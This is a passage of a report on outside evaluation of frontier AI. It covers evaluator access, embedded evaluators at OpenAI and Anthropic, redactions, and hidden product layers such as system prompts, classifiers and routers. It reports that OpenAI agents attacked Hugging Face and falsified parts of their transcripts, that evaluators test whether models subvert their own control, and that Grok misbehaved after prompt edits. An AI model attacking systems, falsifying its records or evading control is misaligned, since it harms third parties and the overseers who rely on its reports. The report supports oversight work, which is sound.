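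Testing that starts shortly before a release misses this period. METR got its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before the launch, so its evaluation could not cover any earlier internal use. If a company never releases a model, release-based testing may never happen, and outsiders may not know the model exists. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, states that OpenAI already had a successor, 6.1, when Astra came out.

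Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal models for this reason, along with the company's security and how it makes safety decisions. At present, the public mostly has to rely on the developer's own measurements. For example, OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra, and the company's monitor flagged 34 of the runs for serious misbehaviour. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement without the employees' conversations and OpenAI's internal code.

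### Why developers restrict access

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They consulted 39 experts and rated how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. The table shows some of their ratings.

| What the evaluator can do | Model theft | Rebuilding the model from know-how | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
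|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Read its internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Change its internals | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| See the training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |

The ratings are expert judgements rather than counts of incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, because someone could remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor. The concern is strongest if evaluators can alter the version that customers use, and much weaker if they fine-tune a separate copy that the developer later deletes.

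The risk of theft is probably developers' best reason for caution, because stolen weights, like published ones, can't be recalled. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and the full set soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Because Meta had handed out the files themselves, the leak is a strong argument for keeping weights on the developer's servers but a weaker one against letting evaluators work with activations there.

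Even numbers that leave the server through an interface can reveal something about the weights. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of d activations, h, by a table of weights, W, to get a score for every possible next token:

z = Wh

The list z may have 100,000 entries or more, but they all depend on the same d numbers. If d were 2, an evaluator could reconstruct the list for any other prompt by scaling and adding the lists from two suitably different prompts. An evaluator who collects many lists and counts how many are independent in this sense therefore learns d, the width of the model. The lists also reveal much about W. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this approach in 2024 to extract part of a commercial model. The approach does not recover the earlier layers, which hold most of the weights.

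A competitor can also copy a model's abilities by training another model on its replies, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek may have done this with large numbers of automated queries. Any customer with an account can try it, so denying access to a few vetted evaluators would do little to prevent it. The risk of distillation is a better reason to hide the raw chain of thought from the public, because those traces would give a copier more to train on.

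Training data and methods are trade secrets, and Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. User privacy is a separate obstacle, because outsiders would need users' conversations to study how people really use a model. OpenAI has promised some customers not to retain their conversations, so it can't always explain in detail why its monitoring stopped one.

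The security risks of access that Charnock and colleagues list also include damage to a company's reputation if concerning behaviour became public. This risk should count for less than the others. Stolen weights could harm people outside the company, but those people may need to know about an accurate finding even if it embarrasses the company.

### Safer ways to give access

Several proposals let evaluators use a model without taking a copy, as with de facto white-box access through an API. A no-export environment lets them work with sensitive material but not copy it out. Hurel and colleagues would add expiring passwords, session logs and security screening of evaluators. Under their proposal, developers would be responsible for the technical controls, and responsibility for most of the other measures would be shared.

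A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer's hardware, could let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer, who could otherwise train the model on them. The developer loads the encrypted weights, the evaluator loads the test, and the enclave releases only the results they have agreed on. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools still need to become more efficient for very large computations and easier to operate. For example, everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

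Most of these measures protect the developer from the evaluator. They give the evaluator less protection, since a dishonest developer could still falsify what an API returns. Evaluators who work on the developer's premises may be able to check more for themselves, but the developer may first require them to sign a restrictive confidentiality agreement.

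## Embedded evaluators and control over what they publish

Outsiders who test a nearly finished model for a few days learn little about how the developer trained it or how the company's own staff use it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began letting a few outsiders work inside their offices and systems. These embedded evaluators have read material that customers and academics can't get, such as raw chains of thought and internal staff surveys. But evaluators need separate permission to publish what they see, and even those with broad access may be allowed to publish little of it.

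### The September pledges

The calls for embedding followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. An embedded team could have looked for it then, but might still have missed it.

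In September Dario Amodei asked every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to doing so at once (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 12 September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

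According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is looser, because a company could keep it without giving anyone the same access as an employee.

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes a standard for outside evaluations, tried to pin down what a credible arrangement would need. More than 100 people signed its open letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

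1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. The developer doesn't own them, has no other significant business with them and doesn't make any payment depend on their findings.
2. Developers admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. The developer has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
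4. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example with lawsuits, and evaluators can count on continued funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Several signatories lead or work for organisations that do this kind of evaluation, so they have an interest in developers admitting more evaluators. But the conditions are still a useful standard for judging the agreements that developers have signed.

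### Six days at OpenAI

The first of the year's main cases came before the pledges. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there at the end of July. In their first private report to OpenAI, they raised questions about how the company had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. They noted in their second report that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI provided a fuller set during a third two-day visit.

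The investigators obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. As the return visits show, being inside let the investigators find gaps in the evidence and ask for more during the inquiry, though OpenAI did not have to agree to their requests.

The investigation covered seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, how OpenAI investigated the attack or how it planned to prevent another one. Readers could therefore learn much about what the agents did, but not whether the company had responded well. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication and did not try to confirm its claims.

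Unrestricted publication would not have fixed some of the evaluation's limits. Even for the questions they could examine, three people could not read all the evidence, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data, and the agents had falsified short passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated.

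OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, which it had agreed in advance could be public. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it. This restriction is fairly mild, and it matters most where the investigators were unsure what an agent had meant, because a reader with only a paraphrase can't check another interpretation against the original wording.

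The investigators also knew that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents, and they write that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. This influence leaves no visible gap in the text. The investigators stand by their substantive conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits.

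### A veto that Anthropic did not use

In October, three METR staff members reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the internal version, and they call it relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning followed from the facts it gave, but to check those facts they would have needed the logs, test results or staff behind the report.

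Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes to the wording and methodology after feedback from Anthropic, but kept all its conclusions. Readers therefore received everything the reviewers wanted to publish, though the review covered a rather small body of evidence.

An unused veto still makes such reviews harder to interpret as a group. If Anthropic had blocked this one, readers might not have known that it existed. A series of published reviews with no redactions could mean that a developer never interferes, or that it blocks the reviews it dislikes. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done so. Jurkovic and colleagues had taken on the review before Anthropic announced its new policy on evaluators, and they expected different terms for future work.

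Under that policy, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools. It kept the right to require certain redactions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports.

### An estimate without most of its evidence

A much deeper METR study produced a report with much larger gaps. It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because AI that helps build better AI could make progress hard to control. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and did about as much work as two and a half full-time employees would have. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing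 power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

METR calls the study "high-access," but Anthropic still set limits. As Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also decline requests. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. That check would have been especially useful to outsiders who wanted to know whether Anthropic puts enough resources into safety.

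METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table lists what METR saw but could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

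In the public figures, Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. A reader who finds 1.4 more convincing can't check whether the hidden evidence would have changed their mind. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. Another expert might therefore have reached a different estimate from the same evidence.

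METR's access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. Anthropic's public Risk Report in August said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the company had passed that level. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also disagreed with Anthropic about an early warning threshold. So Anthropic's right to redact did not prevent METR from publishing criticism of the company.

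### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). Depending on the assessment, the organisations may get access to model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

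Apollo has the largest announced team, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims Apollo will test: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not tried it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

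Three of these claims say that something does not happen. One clear counterexample would refute such a claim, but finding none in a selected part of the records would not prove it, so the breadth of access matters more than usual. EconoTimes reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at an organisation called Nightingale warned that the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive result.

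In its first assessment, METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI and METR also have a preliminary agreement for another test of the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in that system during an earlier three-week exercise. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

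Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz says this looks much like contract work. That may well be useful for safety, but it does less for outsiders than an assessment written for them.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The two organisations plan a broader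 assessment in early 2027.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI says the pilot meets its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz accepts is plausibly true. The pilot can meet those commitments and still fall short of the pledge, because the Accord requires much less. A pilot may also be a sensible way to work out security and procedures before admitting more people. The follow-up with Transluce will be one test of whether OpenAI is using the pilot for that purpose.

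The table compares the terms of five of the year's engagements.

| Engagement | Who and how long | What they can see | Outside the scope | Developer's control over publication | What readers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, OpenAI | Two people from METR and one from Redwood, six days | About 1,300 transcripts; over 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes | Can redact non-public information | Findings, with 30 passages of raw reasoning |
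| Misalignment review, Anthropic | Three METR staff, working from a document | The internal Risk Report | Evidence behind the Risk Report | Can veto or redact | The whole review |
| Research acceleration, Anthropic | METR, about 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | Internal data; about 15 interviews | Division of computing power, dropped midway | Can redact non-public information | Conclusions, without most of the best evidence |
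| Apollo pilot, OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints and records | Models and records OpenAI did not select | Can request redaction of confidential information | Two reports planned |
| Transluce pilot, OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models; selected tests; many transcripts | Tests and models OpenAI did not select | Can request redactions; bars results on internal-only models | One report planned, on released models |

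Readers received more raw material from six days at OpenAI than from METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. This is partly because the subjects differed. A record of agents misbehaving reveals less about how to build a better model than a study of what makes research faster does.

### What meta-transparency can repair

Apollo uses the term "meta-transparency" for the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. METR has a similar right at Anthropic. In practice, the evaluator drafts a report and the developer identifies material it wants removed. They then try to agree on wording that describes the omission without revealing confidential details. The evaluator publishes the rest and states whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions.

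Suppose a report concludes that a model is safe and gives three pieces of evidence, but the developer removed seven others. Meta-transparency lets readers learn that seven are missing and that the evaluator relied heavily on them. Readers can then trust the conclusion less or ask the developer to justify the redactions. Without meta-transparency, they can't tell whether the report included all the evidence. A developer also has a reason to redact less if the evaluator can announce each time that important evidence is missing.

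Readers still can't check whether the evaluator interpreted the seven pieces correctly. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter alongside access. Outsiders can't repeat an analysis without the evidence it used. METR also says that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what the company wanted to protect.

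Evaluators can also report only the limits they know about. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined, which should reveal many restrictions. But Transluce can't request a record it doesn't know exists. Employee-like access would help, because evaluators could search internal systems themselves instead of choosing from what the company offers.

Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to it. This is a safeguard if the committee is willing to act, since it would know about a problem in an internal model that the public report could not mention, but it doesn't help the public judge whether the committee acted well.

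### Whose judgement readers must trust

Since readers can't see the evidence, the evaluator's independence matters a lot. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

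The acceleration study gives some support to both sides. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This was a reasonable precaution, but it also shows how small the field is. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR publicly criticised the redactions, while noting that this could affect its future access to companies. Such an evaluator does more than repeat what the developer wants to hear, but it has a continuing reason to stay on good terms.

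Gyges's point about authority seems the hardest to answer. The law gives a bank supervisor the authority to insist on seeing a record. METR could not insist on the check of Anthropic's computing power, and no degree of personal independence would have changed that.

### The case for keeping evidence secret

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to show the information to evaluators, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic described the redactions in the acceleration study as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

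This is a stronger reason for redaction than protecting profits. If a company has found ways to use AI to speed up AI research, publishing the details could help its rivals do the same, and so increase the danger that METR was investigating. Even the Forum's conditions might not have helped readers, since they allow redactions to protect intellectual property. But the same reason could justify redacting almost any evidence that a sceptic would need to check the estimate, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic redacted more than it had to.

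Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to any reliance on private judgement at this stage. Cotra argues that the science does not yet justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control, and a model might do well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to game such tests. An accountant can certify a company's books because the profession largely agrees on what correct books look like. AI safety researchers still have to develop such standards, and Cotra argues that they can't do so if they see only each other's verdicts.

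Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes a different approach, in which the developer states its safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Evaluators then know what to test, even when much of the evidence stays private. This works best for narrow claims, such as that a monitor covers every internal use of a model. Experts may disagree about what would prove a claim as broad as "training did not encourage subversion", and Cotra's objection is more serious for such claims.

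One compromise would be to let a second evaluator examine the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality rules. The evidence would stay private, but readers would learn whether two groups interpreted it the same way. The Forum has called for something similar, with several evaluators who can publish their disagreements. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly given each evaluator a different subject, so the evaluators won't necessarily test one another's findings.

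### What employees may tell evaluators

Employees may know important facts that never appear in a company's records, such as that a test was rushed or that a manager dismissed a warning. Apollo can't publish information based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

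Some check of this kind is reasonable, because employees can be wrong or may be speculating. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack, some staff put the speed-up from AI as high as twelve times. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers little weight because the respondents had not thought about them for long. But an evaluator can make that judgement without the developer's help. Apollo's terms give OpenAI the most control where an employee's word is the only evidence. Apollo has the right to say that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement, but doing so may be hard without exposing the person who made it.

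Employees also have to feel safe enough to talk. On 9 October, five weeks before it announced the pilot, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

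Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company may reasonably discipline people who mishandle secrets, including people who work on safety. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator, unless they know exactly what the rules allow. The Forum's letter asks for candid one-on-one conversations with staff and for protection against retaliation, but the protection it describes covers evaluators, not the employees who talk to them.

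## System prompts, classifiers and other hidden layers of AI products

An evaluator who has studied a model for months at a developer's offices may know it well but still know little about the product customers use. In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights as two products, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a small number of vetted partners can use Mythos 5, while everyone else gets Fable 5, which has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The software around the weights makes the two perform like different models on some tasks. A developer can change that software much faster than it can retrain a model, and users often can't tell when it has.

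### One message on its way through a product

When a pharmacology student opens the Claude app, selects Fable 5.2 and asks how a snake toxin blocks nerve signals, the software places a system prompt before the question. This set of instructions gives the model the date, describes the product and sets rules for its behaviour. A company that builds a product on Claude can write a different system prompt, so the same weights may power a patient tutor in one app and an assistant that discusses only invoices in another.

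Safety classifiers then screen the request. In Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards, a probe monitors Claude's activations in all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Similar checks cover biology, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists toxicology among the subjects that often trigger them. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memories, so a document that the student attached but never read could cause a block.

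If a classifier flags the question, a router sends it to another model, which for biology is currently Claude Opus 5. Routers can also send hard questions to a model that reasons for longer, as in ChatGPT. The chosen model computes its reply from its weights, but the scaffold determines which tools it can call, how much of the earlier conversation it receives and how long it may reason. A classifier can still stop the reply partway through. The student may see a summary of the model's chain of thought but not the original, and Anthropic blocks attempts to extract it.

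| Layer | Who can alter it, and how fast | Is the user told? | Would the weights reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer, or a company building on the model; within hours | Some developers publish part of it | No |
| Input and output classifiers | Developer; at any time | Usually when they block a request | No |
| Router | Developer; it can switch models for a single message | By a label, or in some cases only on asking | No |
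| Model | Developer; by further training, over days to months | Usually by a new name | Yes, as numbers |
| Tools, memory and other parts of the scaffold | Product team, in any software update; users control some settings | Sometimes | No |
| Summary of the reasoning | Developer; at any time | Users see the summary but not what it omits | No, but running the weights produces the raw reasoning |

A fault can start in a system prompt, a classifier or any other hidden layer of an AI product. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) write in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that faults can also arise from the way components fit together, and that testing the model alone won't detect these.

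### Grok's instructions

In 2025, changes to the instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, twice caused it to misbehave. In one case, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the system prompt to direct Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had not asked. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI called the change unauthorised and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could review every change.

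Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person who made the edit bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised stricter checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident in February.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Anyone following the prompts on GitHub would naturally have suspected that the new line was the cause.

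According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI instead said that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which affected how Grok interpreted posts on X. The update was live for 16 hours. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

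The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, compared this account with the history of xAI's published prompts. One of the instructions xAI blamed told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", but that sentence did not appear anywhere in the history. Willison concluded that publishing prompts by hand was inadequate and that xAI should publish each new one on GitHub automatically.

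The explanation may well be correct, but outsiders couldn't test it. With Grok's weights and both sets of instructions, an auditor could have run the same posts through the model with and without the old lines and counted the antisemitic replies. The experiment would also have tested whether the model itself contributed, since a differently trained model might have responded better to the same instructions. Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on were probably also factors.

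### Switched models and weakened answers

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a plan to send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model, complained that a different model was answering them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a safety router, which switched models for individual messages when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects. He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

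Users who didn't ask would not have known about the rerouting. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had first presented the idea as a safeguard for "acute distress", a narrower category than emotional subjects, and that users had identified a separate model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". Subscribers could not turn the router off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. OpenAI later put a "Used GPT-5" note under some rerouted replies, according to a user who quotes it in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*.

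Sending a distressed person to a more careful model is a reasonable precaution. But a researcher who used ChatGPT that September to study how GPT-4o responds to distressed people could have been measuring GPT-5 without realising it.

In February 2026, OpenAI rerouted requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, when they came from accounts that its systems suspected of risky cybersecurity work. On 12 February a paying customer noticed that the replies had become slower and felt different, turned on logging and found GPT-5.2 named as the model. The customer posted the log under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* said that a test version of one program already displayed a notice when requests were rerouted and that the other programs would do so within days. OpenAI now describes a different response to suspicious traffic through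 its API, in which the customer may temporarily lose access to the model and receives an explicit error.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the app openly switched to Claude Opus 4.8 if a user asked about hacking or biology. If a user asked for help with building frontier language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well and without telling the user. Anthropic has since rewritten this part of its system card, but Willison (2026) and thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* preserve the original. To weaken the answers, Anthropic planned to alter the prompt, shift the model's activations in a chosen direction or apply a small set of extra trained weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

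*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the backlash began within hours. Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the "secret sabotage" helped people who argue that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible. The company said that hiding it had let them release Fable 5 sooner (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes time to make one robust enough, while an invisible safeguard can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms.

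Calling the safeguard "secret" was a slight exaggeration, because Anthropic had disclosed it, though only in a 319-page document. But even a customer who had read every page couldn't have told whether a particular answer had been weakened. The safeguard affected a tiny share of traffic, but probably affected some of the people best placed to study the model. An outside researcher measuring how well Fable 5 could do AI research might have mistaken a deliberate limit for a lack of ability.

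Visibility also had a drawback, as Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers. It has kept changing them since. On 6 August it updated the biology classifier in its own apps and platform, with the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. Until those were updated, the same model could accept a question from one customer and refuse it from another who had bought access elsewhere.

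### Changes to the scaffold

In early 2026 many programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, had become worse. Its models' weights had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in the software around them:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long delays could make the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
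- On 26 March it tried to save money and time by clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. One evaluation later found that this line reduced performance by 3%, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

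Anthropic announced the first change in the program, and people using Claude Code could set the level themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that customers with the Pro versions of Cowork, a related product, could not change the default at the time. Anthropic could not have announced the bug because it didn't know about it. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause.

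By then, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip maker AMD, had published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files and more than 234,000 tool calls, according to *Mystery solved*. Records like these can show that a product has changed, but not which layer caused the change. Anthropic found the 3% drop by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and comparing the results, which Laurenzo could not do. An auditor with only the weights would have found nothing wrong, and neither would a customer using the API, which the changes did not affect.

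The scaffold also affects how capable a model appears in formal tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated hacking exercises when the scaffold preserved the important parts of a long session as the context window filled up. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit, so a low score may mean only that the evaluator stopped too soon.

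Other scaffold changes matter much less. In ExploitBench, a test of how far a model gets towards a working attack on software, Anthropic set the scaffold to prompt Mythos 5 to keep trying whenever it stopped early. The average score rose from 10.44 to 10.75 out of 16. Evaluators therefore have to measure a scaffold's effect for each model and task, and can't correct an old score by adding a fixed amount.

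Layers outside the model can also change the results of safety tests. Anthropic's main alignment assessment tested Fable 5 without these layers and found it about as open to misuse as Opus 4.8. In a smaller set of about 440 investigations, another AI tried to get Fable 5 to cooperate with misuse while its safeguards were in place, and Fable 5 seemed less open to misuse than Opus 4.8 under the same conditions. But more than half of the conversations had switched to Opus 4.8 at some point, so the result is poor evidence of how Fable 5 itself responds to misuse, though it is good evidence about the product.

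### What the companies publish

Anthropic publishes more about its prompts than most of its competitors do. Its *System prompts* gives the core instructions for Claude's website and mobile apps. These instructions do not apply to the API. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic also keeps earlier versions online but does not include the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork. Anthropic has changed some models' prompts without renaming the models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, got a new prompt in January 2026, three months after its release.

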